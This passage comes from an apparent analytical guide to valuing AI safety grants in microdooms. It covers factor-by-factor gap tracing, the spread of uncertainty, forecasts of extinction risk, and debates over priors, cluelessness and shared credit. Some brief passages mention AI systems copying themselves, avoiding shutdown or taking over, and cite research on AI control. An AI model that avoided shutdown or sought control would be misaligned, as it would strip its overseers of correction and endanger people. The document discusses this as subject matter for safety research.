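| Relative values, middle anchor | not stated | 39 |
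| Top-down, 2023 post, logarithmic, 1,100 workers | above 20% | 19 |
| Relative values, anchored to the pathway estimates | 10% | 13 |
| Top-down, 2023 post, linear | above 20% | 12 |
| Pathway estimate | 10% | 11 |
| Top-down, Hazem, corrected baseline | 25% | 4.8 |
| Top-down, Sempere, mean | not stated | 4.1 |
| Relative values, low anchor | 10% | 3.9 |
| Top-down, Hazem, the example's own baseline | 10% | 1.9 |
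| Research years, weighted by topic | 10% | 1.4 |
| Top-down, Sempere, median | not stated | 1.1 |
| Top-down, Denkenberger and colleagues, averages multiplied | 5.4% | 0.5 |
| Pathway, Rethink Priorities' default settings | not stated | 0.44 |
| Top-down, 2026 donor ranking | not stated | 0.25 |
| Top-down, Hazem, mistaken baseline | 0.75% | 0.14 |
| Top-down, Denkenberger and colleagues, midpoint | 5.4% | 0.13 |

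Eleven of the 19 estimates lie between 0.4 and 13, but they are not all independent. Three use Hazem's figure for the field's total research, and the estimate of 13 reuses the guesses behind the estimate of 11.

### Trace the gap factor by factor

An evaluator can trace a gap by writing both estimates as products of the same factors, then dividing one by the other a factor at a time. The 2023 post's logarithmic model and the 2026 calculator are a good test, because they put a career at just under 50 microdooms and at 0.018, a ratio of about 2,700. Both fit this formula:

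**microdooms per career = 1.44 × reducible risk × return per doubling × (career's research years ÷ field's research years) × share nobody else would have done**

Reducible risk is the amount of risk, in microdooms, that research could remove. The return per doubling is the fraction of reducible risk that is removed when the field's research doubles. In the 2023 model, that fraction is ln 2 ÷ ln 100,000, or 6%.

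| Factor | 2023 post | 2026 calculator | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible risk | 20 points | 0.75 points | 27 | 42% |
| Return per doubling | 6% | 5% | 1.2 | 2% |
| Career's research years | 5 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 14% |
| Field's research years | 1,750 | 15,000 | 8.6 | 27% |
| Share nobody else would have done | 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 15% |
| **All factors** | **50 microdooms** | **0.018 microdooms** | **2,700** | **100%** |

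The last column divides the logarithm of each ratio by the logarithm of 2,700. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the shares add up to 100%.

If the assumed career were 30 years instead of five, the third ratio would be 18 and the fourth 1.4. Their product would still be 25, because the post counts a newcomer as 1/350 of the field however long people stay. The career in the calculator is short because it ends when AGI arrives, around 2033. With the calculator's latest date, around 2040, the same student would do about 7.6 quality-adjusted years of research. An evaluator who makes that change should also raise the field's total, because everyone else would have longer to work too.

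The largest row comes mostly from a mistake. Hazem's 0.75% should have been 25%, and correcting it reduces the first ratio from 27 to 0.8 and the whole gap from 2,700 to 81. The running example narrows the gap further, because it sets how much work the grant pays for and assumes that nobody else would have done it. The two models then give 60 and 4.8 microdooms, a factor of about 12, and most of that comes from the size of the field's total. The size of that total is a narrower question than whether AI safety research is worthwhile, and two evaluators could make some progress on it by agreeing how quickly old research goes out of date.

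Hazem was less confident about the return per doubling than about any other input, but it explains only 2% of the gap because the two models happen to use similar guesses for it. Tracing a gap shows where two people differ, so it can easily miss an input that neither of them knows if their guesses are similar.

For the same reason, tracing is also worth doing when two estimates match. The linear model gives 12 and the pathway estimate gives 11, but the linear model assumes a baseline above 20%. Scaled to a 10% baseline, it would give 6 or less.

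At a 10% baseline, the calculator gives 1.9 microdooms, compared with 11 from the pathway estimate. Both methods assume that the work would not have happened without the grant. One of the 11 microdooms comes from the trainee's influence on decisions, which the calculator leaves out. The other ten come from four quality-adjusted years of research, or 2.5 per year, compared with 0.48 in the calculator. To get 2.5 from the calculator, an evaluator would have to set the return per doubling to 26%. An evaluator who believes that doubling all AI safety research would remove only 5% of the risk should therefore lower the guesses in the pathway estimate or explain why this grant is five times as productive as the field.

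### Find the factor that causes most of the spread

One evaluator working alone can ask a related question: which input accounts for most of the uncertainty in the answer? If the inputs are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves, the variances of the logarithms add. For a product X = A × B × C,

**Var(ln X) = Var(ln A) + Var(ln B) + Var(ln C)**

If a factor's 90% range runs from L to H, the standard deviation of its logarithm is ln(H/L) ÷ 3.29, because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The 3.29 is the same for every factor and cancels, so

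**share of the spread due to A = [ln(H/L) for A]² ÷ the sum of the same squares for all factors**

Suppose an evaluator gives these 90% ranges for the running example, whose six researcher-years count as four quality-adjusted ones:

| Factor | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom | Squared logarithm | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.4% to 25% | 62.5 | 17.1 | 40% |
| Return per doubling | 0.1% to 10% | 100 | 21.2 | 49% |
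| Field's research years | 5,000 to 45,000 | 9 | 4.8 | 11% |

The squares add up to 43.1. The square root of that is 6.57, so the top of the 90% range for the answer is about 700 times the bottom (e^6.57). The median is 0.12 microdooms, and the range runs from 0.005 to 3.2.

Multiplying the three ratios would give 56,000, but that requires every factor to be at the same extreme at once. Sempere writes that multiplying many wide distributions will often produce narrower ones, which is true only in comparison with the 56,000. In relative terms, the product of independent factors is always more uncertain than any one of them, and here the product's ratio of 700 is seven times the widest ratio in the table.

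The evaluator can use the shares to decide what to investigate. If the evaluator somehow learned the exact return per doubling, the ratio of top to bottom would fall from 700 to about 110. Learning the exact baseline would lower it to about 160, and learning the exact count of the field's research would lower it only to about 490.

Correlated factors add an extra term, twice the covariance of their logarithms. People who think AI is very dangerous often think so because they expect the technical problem to be hard, so a high baseline may go with a low return. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two, the 700 shrinks to about 135. The shares then no longer have a clear meaning, because the extra term belongs to both factors.

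### Forecasts of the baseline

Forecasters have put far more work into the baseline than into any other factor. The largest effort was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have strong records on questions that resolve within a year or two, and experts on various risks. They debated in teams and could earn money by persuading others. According to a summary that Hadshar co-wrote with the institute, the median superforecaster ended up giving a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

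These medians conceal much larger disagreements. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero answers, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, reports that debate produced minimal convergence and calls this the study's most puzzling scientific question. Some participants blamed the format, in which they read hasty notes by anonymous teammates and often waited a week for a reply.

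A second project in 2023 gave people a better chance to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, and had them talk for eight weeks, partly by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's moved from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4's release.

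The groups also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the worried group expected this in 2045. Moving the unit's end date would make the baselines look similar, but it wouldn't settle what a grant is worth, because a tool for testing today's models is much more likely to help in 2045 than in 2450.

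Track records don't yet show which forecasters to believe. By the time of the institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

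Superforecasters who considered a world with AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070 gave more than four times the risk they gave otherwise. Their estimate for that world was about 1%, so an evaluator who expects AGI within a decade can't consistently use their 0.38% estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest forecasts also depend on the speed of AI progress. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026. If progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the chance is 10%. Most people could survive such a catastrophe, so neither figure is an extinction forecast. The fivefold difference is encouraging in one way, because by 2030 everyone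 will know which scenario came true.

AI researchers and other forecasters mostly give estimates between those of the sceptics and the worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, only 15% of those contacted, and their median estimate for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within a hundred years was 5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the mean forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026 for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was also 5%, of which about 3 percentage points came from AI. At the high end, 59 attendees of a 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, but people who think the danger is negligible rarely go to such summits.

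The last column below shows what the running example would be worth under each forecast, assuming a return of 5% per doubling and 15,000 research years in the field.

| Forecasters | Event, by about 2100 | Median | Grant, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 0.12% | 0.02 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | 0.38% | 0.07 |
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction | 3% | 0.6 |
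| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% | 1.0 |
| Worried participants, 2023 | extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 20% | 3.8 |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% | 4.8 |

Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because disempowerment is a broader category than extinction. But the sceptical and worried participants in 2023 answered the same question and still differed by a factor of about 170. Since months of argument didn't get such people to agree, two evaluators with different baselines would do better to calculate the grant's value at both baselines than to try to agree on one.

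### Effects of the question's format

How an interviewer asks for a small probability can change the answer more than any of these disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave median probabilities by 2100 of 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, it listed examples of known odds, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause (750,000 times lower) and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI (600,000 times lower).

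The running example is worth 0.4 microdooms at the first AI baseline and less than a millionth of a microdoom at the second.

It's unclear which answer better reflects what people believe. Someone who has to give a percentage and thinks an event is very unlikely may say 1% or 2% because those sound like small numbers. But a list of examples that includes the chance of a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million) encourages people to give very long odds. The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it can't separate their effects. Readers of the results suggested testing the two separately, for instance by asking for odds but using everyday examples such as the roll of a die.

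Experts and superforecasters are probably less suggestible than the public, as an employee of the institute argued in the same discussion. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect, of three or four orders of magnitude, would transform the estimates. Nobody in the discussion knew of a test on either group. However, the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%, so the experts' median of 3% may partly reflect what they had just read.

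The survey of AI researchers also contains an inconsistency. One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. A different group was asked only about cases caused by humans' inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The 2022 survey found the same two medians, so chance is a poor explanation.

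Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Pathway estimates consist of small probabilities, so his warning applies equally to them. An evaluator can at least ask a specialist to estimate the probability of each step twice, some days apart, first as a percentage and then as odds. If the specialist says 2% the first time and 1 in 1,000 the second, the estimate for that step is uncertain by a factor of at least 20.

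### Returns to research

Nobody appears to have measured how much risk a doubling of AI safety research removes. The 5% in the calculator and the 0.1% to 10% in the resilient-foods paper are guesses. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* also proposed "an x% reduction of risk per doubling over some range" but didn't choose a value for x.

A constant return per doubling implies that the tenth doubling of the field removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the first. If safety requires solving one specific problem, early doublings might achieve little, the doubling that solves it might remove most of the risk, and later ones would add little. The 5% figure is then an average over doublings with very different effects, and its usefulness for the next grant depends on how close the field is to a solution.

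Researchers can measure how much a technique reduces bad behaviour in tests, and could plot that reduction against the amount of research that produced it. This would measure progress on the tests, and converting that progress into a reduction in existential risk would require the same kind of guess as before, about how much a lower failure rate reduces the chance of catastrophe.

So the factor that accounts for about half the spread in the worked example also has the least evidence. Another round of baseline forecasts would not narrow the disagreement over that factor.

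### Means, medians and inverses

Two evaluators can use identical inputs and still publish very different answers because they summarise the results differently. For a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of σ,

**mean = median × e^(σ²/2)**

In the worked example σ is 2.0, so the mean (0.89 microdooms) is 7.3 times the median (0.12). Almost two thirds of that mean comes from the top 5% of cases, in which the grant averts more than 3.2 microdooms. An evaluator who reports the mean should check that those cases are believable.

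Averaging prices makes the disagreement worse, because the average price is not the inverse of the average effect. Suppose a $1 million grant has an even chance of averting 1 basis point of risk or only 0.001 basis points. The average effect is about 0.5 basis points, so a funder who makes many independent grants like this will pay about $2 million per basis point. But the price per basis point is $1 million in the good case and $1 billion in the bad one, which averages to about $500 million.

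Sempere's model of AI safety research is an extreme example:

| Summary | As reported | As a price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Median price | $26.7 million per basis point | $26.7 million |
| Mean price | $93.8 billion per basis point | $93.8 billion |
| Median effect | 0.0374 basis points per $1 million | $26.7 million |
| Mean effect | 0.1358 basis points per $1 million | $7.4 million |

The two medians agree because inverting every result reverses the order of the results but leaves the middle one in place. The two means, however, differ by a factor of almost 13,000. The mean price is hardly meaningful, because the price has a standard deviation of $70 trillion. Even with a million simulated draws, chance alone would typically move the mean by about $70 billion from one run to the next.

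The funding bars have a milder version of the same problem. Sempere's low bar of $5.4 million is a mean price, while the high bar of about $3 billion is a median. Using medians for both gives $4.2 million and $3.2 billion, and using the inverse of the mean effect for both gives $3.5 million and $1.5 billion. These differences are small compared with the gap between the two bars, but they could change the decision on a grant that falls near one of them.

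In the worked example, whether the grant is funded could depend on the summary statistic. The median price is about $250 million per basis point, the mean price is about $1.8 billion, and the cost divided by the mean effect is $34 million. Only the last is below a $100 million limit. A funder who wants to avert as much risk as possible on average should use that figure, although choosing the grants with the highest estimated effects also tends to select overestimates.

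Even a correct mean can be a poor prediction of what a funder will achieve if every grant shares the same uncertainties. In the example with two equally likely outcomes, a hundred independent grants would produce close to the average. But in the worked example, all the uncertainty is about the baseline, the return per doubling and the size of the field, which are the same for every grant. A hundred such grants would avert an expected 89 microdooms, but there is an 84% chance that they would avert fewer than that and a 50% chance that they would avert fewer than 12.

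An evaluator who combines other people's forecasts faces the same choice. The researchers' median probability that AI will ever cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, and their mean was 16.2%, so using the mean instead of the median more than triples the value of every grant. The mean is reasonable if each respondent is equally likely to be right. The median is less affected by careless or extreme answers, and in the tournament, the median of everyone's short-term forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. However, those questions had answers by 2025, and few involved probabilities as uncertain as the risk of extinction.

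## Decide whether the common unit means anything

An evaluator who has found why two estimates disagree may still doubt that either number means anything. Critics object that such figures are based on guesses and can't be tested, that credit for shared results is counted twice, and that the figures hide doubts about whether the work helps at all.

### The case for the unit

Two evaluators can agree that the running example's grant is worth 11 microdooms even if one expects the future to hold 10^20 people and the other expects 10^40. In expected lives, their answers would differ by a factor of 10^20. (They do need the same end date and definition of doom.)

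A funder can also add up estimates in a common unit, at least roughly, and check whether the total for a whole portfolio is plausible. The earlier sum, for example, made 11 microdooms per grant look too high. A funder couldn't run this check if reviewers had only called the 6,000 grants promising.

Published numbers also let other people find mistakes, such as the tenfold error in Sempere's range estimate for GovAI and Hazem's mistaken baseline risk. A grantmaker who relied only on a feeling that GovAI was outstanding might have been just as wrong, but nobody could have identified the mistake.

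Sempere used to think that estimating basis points directly would cost too much. By the end of *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, he believed that evaluators could do it "meaningfully", "although at some expense". He sounded more doubtful in July 2026, when he published his old essay on funding thresholds. He wrote in an opening note that he could no longer produce such work, having "lost the youthful innocence" to think it worth the effort given how funding institutions behave. This is a complaint about funders, and an estimate can be sound even if nobody uses it and the effort of making it is wasted.

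### What "11 microdooms" could mean

The figure could describe an **objective quantity**, a fact about how much the grant changes the chance of catastrophe, whatever anyone believes. This requires real chances of the right kind to exist. If everything is already determined, a catastrophe is either certain or impossible with the grant, and likewise without it. The grant's objective effect is then almost certainly zero, and otherwise a million microdooms averted or a million added.

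It could also be a report of someone's credence, or degree of belief. In that case, the evaluator thinks the probability of a catastrophe is 10% without the grant and 9.9989% with it. Another evaluator with different information can report 0.1 microdooms, and both can be reporting their beliefs accurately. Either evaluator's beliefs can still be inconsistent or poorly supported by the evidence.

Finally, a microdoom could be a **bookkeeping score** for ranking grants. If a funder divided every score and the funding bar by 50, the ranking would stay the same and the same grants would be funded. On this reading, the score has to put better grants above worse ones, but it doesn't have to match anyone's beliefs about existential risk.

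### Estimates built on guesses

The best-known attack on explicit estimates is *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), written for the charity evaluator GiveWell by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He criticized people who multiply several rough guesses and treat the product as the expected value because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high.

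Karnofsky compares this to choosing a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A beer-rating site avoids the mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what a person should expect before seeing evidence about the particular case. The weaker the evidence, the closer the final estimate should stay to the prior.

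For a grant whose prior and estimate both have lognormal uncertainty, the correction is

**corrected median = prior median^(1 − w) × raw estimate^w**

**w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)**

with both variances taken on the logarithms. In the running example, the raw estimate is 11 microdooms. For the prior, suppose that a typical $300,000 grant averts a third of a microdoom, which is the average if ten years of spending at the 2026 rate removes 2 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that the 90% range for such grants extends a factor of 10 either side of that figure, and that the 90% range for the estimate's error is a factor of 30 either way.

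| Evidence | Raw estimate | Weight w | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate, error factor 30 | 11 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Three independent estimates, error factor 30 each | 11 | 0.58 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Another grant: one estimate, error factor 3 | 6 | 0.81 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The correction changes decisions. At $5.4 million per basis point, the grant needed to avert 5.6 microdooms. The raw estimate is well above that threshold, but the corrected mean of 2.0 is below it. The correction also reverses the ranking of the two grants, because the estimate of 6 has better evidence. Cutting every estimate by 90%, a habit Karnofsky criticises, would have left the wrong grant ranked first.

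A very rough estimate can even count for less as it gets larger. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and somebody estimates an action's value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected value is

**X ÷ (X² + 1)**

which is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.01 when X is 100. Karnofsky uses this to explain why nobody should hand money to a stranger who threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people. The result depends on the bell curves, though. With the lognormal curves in the table and a fixed error factor, a larger estimate always gives a larger corrected value.

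Toby Ord agreed with the correction in the comments, comparing it to expecting someone who scores 150 on one IQ test to score lower on the next. But he thought Karnofsky had conflated two questions: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate that value. In Ord's view, a raw estimate that ignores the prior is a miscalculated expected value. The corrected figure of 2.0 is still in microdooms, so the argument doesn't undermine the unit. It does show that the raw 11 isn't a credence, because that figure leaves out much of what the evaluator knows.

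A version of the objection that is harder to answer is that nobody can do the correction properly. Karnofsky thought people usually couldn't put their prior into a formula without losing information, and preferred to state an intuition openly as an intuition. One reader showed how much the prior depends on the assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness. If a charity estimated to save a life for $100 is in the top 5% of its kind, and the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they span only one order of magnitude, it does so for $260. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded Anthropic, went further than Ord allowed. He argued that expected value may be the wrong level of description, and that using it may be like trying to explain the Second World War by simulating every elementary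 particle.

Estimates in global health start from real data on deaths and disease, but GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reported serious flaws in a leading source of these estimates. Checking the data eventually exposed the flaws, but microdoom estimates are harder to check.

Karnofsky returned to the subject in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means putting a best guess on every question into one model and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means considering the decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of any that is very uncertain, however large its numbers. His example compares a vaccine charity with research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker discounts the value of the research by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which divides it by 8,000, but the research still wins because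 the initial number was so large. A cluster thinker treats that calculation as one weak point in favour of the research, alongside stronger evidence that the vaccine charity is better run and has expert support.

Every conversion into microdooms is sequence thinking. A cluster thinker could still use one as one perspective among several, and Karnofsky wanted people to keep making such calculations. He thought the world needed more sequence thinking because it exposes assumptions to criticism and produces unconventional ideas. He wrote that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analysis had probably done more to make its staff clarify and debate their views than to establish which charities were better.

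Limiting a perspective's influence also has a drawback. Under Karnofsky's approach, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. If the best tenth of AI safety work does 90% of the good, a funder who caps every large number will miss much of what matters. Another commenter on the 2011 post pointed out that intuition often fails to register differences of several orders of magnitude. A cap therefore makes most sense for a claim that only one model supports. The second row of the table suggests relaxing it when people reach a similar figure by methods that don't rely on the same guesses.

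### When even the sign is unclear

A correction towards a prior still assumes that the evaluator can put one probability on everything. Philosophers who write about cluelessness have questioned that assumption. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes simple from complex cases. Driving to the shop is a simple case. It might delay a stranger and change which children are born over the next century, but the driver has no reason to expect the change to be good rather than bad, and so can treat the possibilities as balanced. In a complex case, a person has some reasons to think the unforeseen effects favour one option, other reasons to think they favour the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. AI safety research looks like a complex case, because it might catch a fatal flaw but might also make companies complacent.

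One way to model this state of mind replaces a single probability function with a set of them, each of which the evidence permits. For each function p in the set, a grant's effect in microdooms is

**Δ(p) = 1,000,000 × [p(catastrophe without the grant) − p(catastrophe with it)]**

Suppose the set contains p₁, under which the running example averts 11 microdooms, and p₂, under which it adds 5. The grant's effect is then a set of numbers that includes +11 and −5. To get a single number, the evaluator has to give p₁ some weight v and calculate

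**11v − 5(1 − v) = 16v − 5**

The number of microdooms is 9.4 if v is 0.9, 3 if v is 0.5, and −1.8 if v is 0.2. It changes sign at v = 0.31. The number depends on an arbitrary choice of v, because if the evidence supported a particular v, the evaluator would have had a single probability function from the start.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes that one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every function in the set. Here the grant is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, and the two aren't equal either. A small improvement doesn't change this. If the applicants add something that averts one more microdoom under every function, the ends of the range move from −5 and 11 to −4 and 12. The improved grant is better than the original, but still not better than doing nothing.

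The rule also means that a funder can't rely on the amount of output to compare grants. A grant that produces twice as much as the running example has effects of 22 under p₁ and −10 under p₂, which are 11 higher and 5 lower than the example's. A funder therefore can't rank the two grants, even though a bookkeeping score would always put the larger one first.

DiGiovanni thinks almost every attempt to improve the world as a whole is in this position, because people are unaware of most possible consequences. They can name only broad categories, such as "misaligned AI takes over", each of which covers very different futures. The considerations that occur to them also aren't a fair sample of those that matter, since people tend to notice the ones that interest them or make their plans look good.

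His worked example is research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they try to. He lets the research change the probability of a permanent AI takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points, and says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air". In two of his cases, the research cuts that probability by the full 2 points, averting 20,000 microdooms of AI takeover. The research does good overall if a future under benevolent humans is worth 2 units, but does harm if that future is worth only 0.2 units, less than the 0.7 he assigns to a future under rogue AI. Most funders would reject the second valuation, and anyone who uses the unit is already assuming that they do.

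Greaves and MacAskill doubt that the uncertainty is this severe. DiGiovanni quotes them as saying that no reasonable set of probability functions includes even one under which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. He replies that they understate how often such efforts could backfire. That risk depends on the kind of work, since a specialised test for hidden abilities has fewer ways to do harm than a project that helps a company sell its models. If the test's effects ranged from +0.1 to +11 microdooms, it would beat doing nothing under every function. If it cost $300,000, it would also clear a bar of $500 million per basis point, which at that price requires 0.06 microdooms. If it cost $5.4 million, the required reduction would fall within the test's range, so the rule would give no answer.

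Other critics reject sets of probabilities altogether. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. Imagine someone whose probability for a claim is anywhere from 10% to 80%, who is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Each bet looks good under some of the person's probabilities and bad under others, so the person may turn down both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's argument relies on principles of rationality that are too strong, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

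A practical defence of best guesses seems more relevant to funders. In the "sceptical response" to complex cluelessness, a person estimates the long-term effects as well as possible and picks the option with the highest expected value. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Greaves herself allowed that this response might be correct. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, collects similar replies. Lewis argues that people make better decisions with precise estimates, and that some trust in guesses about which actions help is justified because forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions. Carl Shulman adds that replacing precise probabilities with coarser ones makes predictions worse. The AI researcher Nate Soares points out that everyone has to choose something in the end.

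DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to pick one option over another, and that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting the fate of civilisation. He also rejects the popular assumption that unknown effects cancel out, arguing that not knowing whether the effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance.

DiGiovanni's case against false precision is stronger than his rule for choosing. The rule requires a funder to suspend judgement whenever the permitted functions disagree about whether a grant reduces risk, even if the grant averts 11 microdooms under 999 of them and adds a thousandth of a microdoom under only one. DiGiovanni would say that counting functions gives them equal weights, which is also arbitrary. But a funder who refuses to weigh the functions at all has no more reason to keep the money than to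 spend it.

An evaluator with imprecise beliefs should therefore report a range, here −5 to 11, and state what would have to be true at each end. A funder can then pick one number from the range to rank grants, but that number is a score the funder has adopted, not the evaluator's credence. If objective chances exist, the grant may still have one definite effect on them, but nobody can estimate it.

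### Two claims to the same reduction

Microdooms don't always add up, even when every probability is known exactly. Suppose a paper describes how to remove a dangerous flaw and a tool detects which models have it. An AI company needs both, and together they avert 10 microdooms. The paper's funder claims all 10 because the whole benefit would disappear without the paper. The tool's funder claims 10 for the same reason, so the two claims add up to 20.

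Shapley values divide the benefit by imagining that the contributions arrive one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each adds on arrival. If v(S) is the risk averted by a set of contributions S, the paper's share is

**½ × [v(paper) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(paper and tool) − v(tool)]**

The first output to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 10, so each gets 5. The table also covers a case where either output would be enough alone, and one where the paper does some good without the tool.

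| Microdooms | Both needed | Either is enough | Paper helps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averted by the paper alone | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Averted by the tool alone | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Averted by both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lost without the paper | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lost without the tool | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum of the two losses | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Shapley split (paper, tool) | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 |

The claims add up to too much when outputs depend on one another and too little when they can replace one another. Dividing the benefit equally among contributors, which is close to Sempere's rough correction, matches the Shapley split in the first two columns but not in the third. Sempere calls exact Shapley values "even more impossible" than randomised trials, because they require knowing what would have happened with every combination of contributors. Two contributors have four combinations, counting the one with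 neither, and 20 have more than a million.

A defender of the unit can reply that a funder needs to know only the difference its own grant will make, and doesn't have to divide credit. That works when everyone else's decision is settled. Suppose each output costs $300,000 and the bar is $5.4 million per basis point, so each grant must avert at least 5.6 microdooms. If another funder has already paid for the tool, paying for the paper averts 10 microdooms, which easily clears the bar. A funder who used the Shapley share of 5 would wrongly turn it down.

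If neither funder has decided, the same reasoning misleads both. Each expects the other to pay, credits its own grant with all 10 microdooms, and goes ahead. Together they spend $600,000 to avert 10 microdooms, but at that bar the money should avert 11.1. If each had credited its grant with its Shapley share of 5 microdooms, both would have correctly declined to fund.

An evaluator should say what the estimate assumes about other people's grants. For a bookkeeping score, a funder can simply choose any rule for splitting credit and apply it to everyone.

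### No outcome to score

Weather forecasters improve because they can check their forecasts against whether it rained. An evaluator will never observe an event that confirms a grant averted 11 microdooms, and even a second Earth for comparison wouldn't be enough. If the baseline risk were 10%, an experimenter would need about 12 billion copies of the world with the grant and another 12 billion without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual level of statistical significance.

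The figure can still be meaningful as a credence, since people have degrees of belief about many things that nobody will ever check, such as whether a particular ancient battle took place. But because nobody will check the figure, an evaluator lacks the usual way of finding out whose beliefs deserve attention and has to rely on partial tests.

Internal consistency is the easiest test to run. In Sempere's experiment with nine grants, the two ranges that one person gave for the same grant often didn't overlap, and *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* suggests that the ranges were generally too narrow. This test can expose bad estimates but can't confirm good ones, because someone who overstates every effect a thousandfold can still be perfectly consistent.

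Forecasts of intermediate events can be checked against what happens. Within a few years, an evaluator can learn how often developers run tools like the one in the running example, how often those tools reveal something new, and how often anyone changes plans as a result. Those are three of the five numbers in the tool's chain. The other two, the baseline risk and the chance that the change of plan prevents the catastrophe, would remain guesses. If each of those two has a 90% range of a factor of 5 either way, and the errors are independent, the tool's value would have a 90% range of 0.4 to 39 microdooms even if the evaluator knew the other three numbers exactly.

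The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find near-term events that bear on the baseline itself, using a method called conditional trees. An interviewer asks an expert which event, whose outcome will be clear by a date such as 2030, would most change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The expert then estimates how likely the event is and how likely extinction would be with and without it. Further events can branch off each outcome, forming a tree. In a 2024 study, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions. It then used conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters to calculate how informative each question was. On average, the questions due to resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

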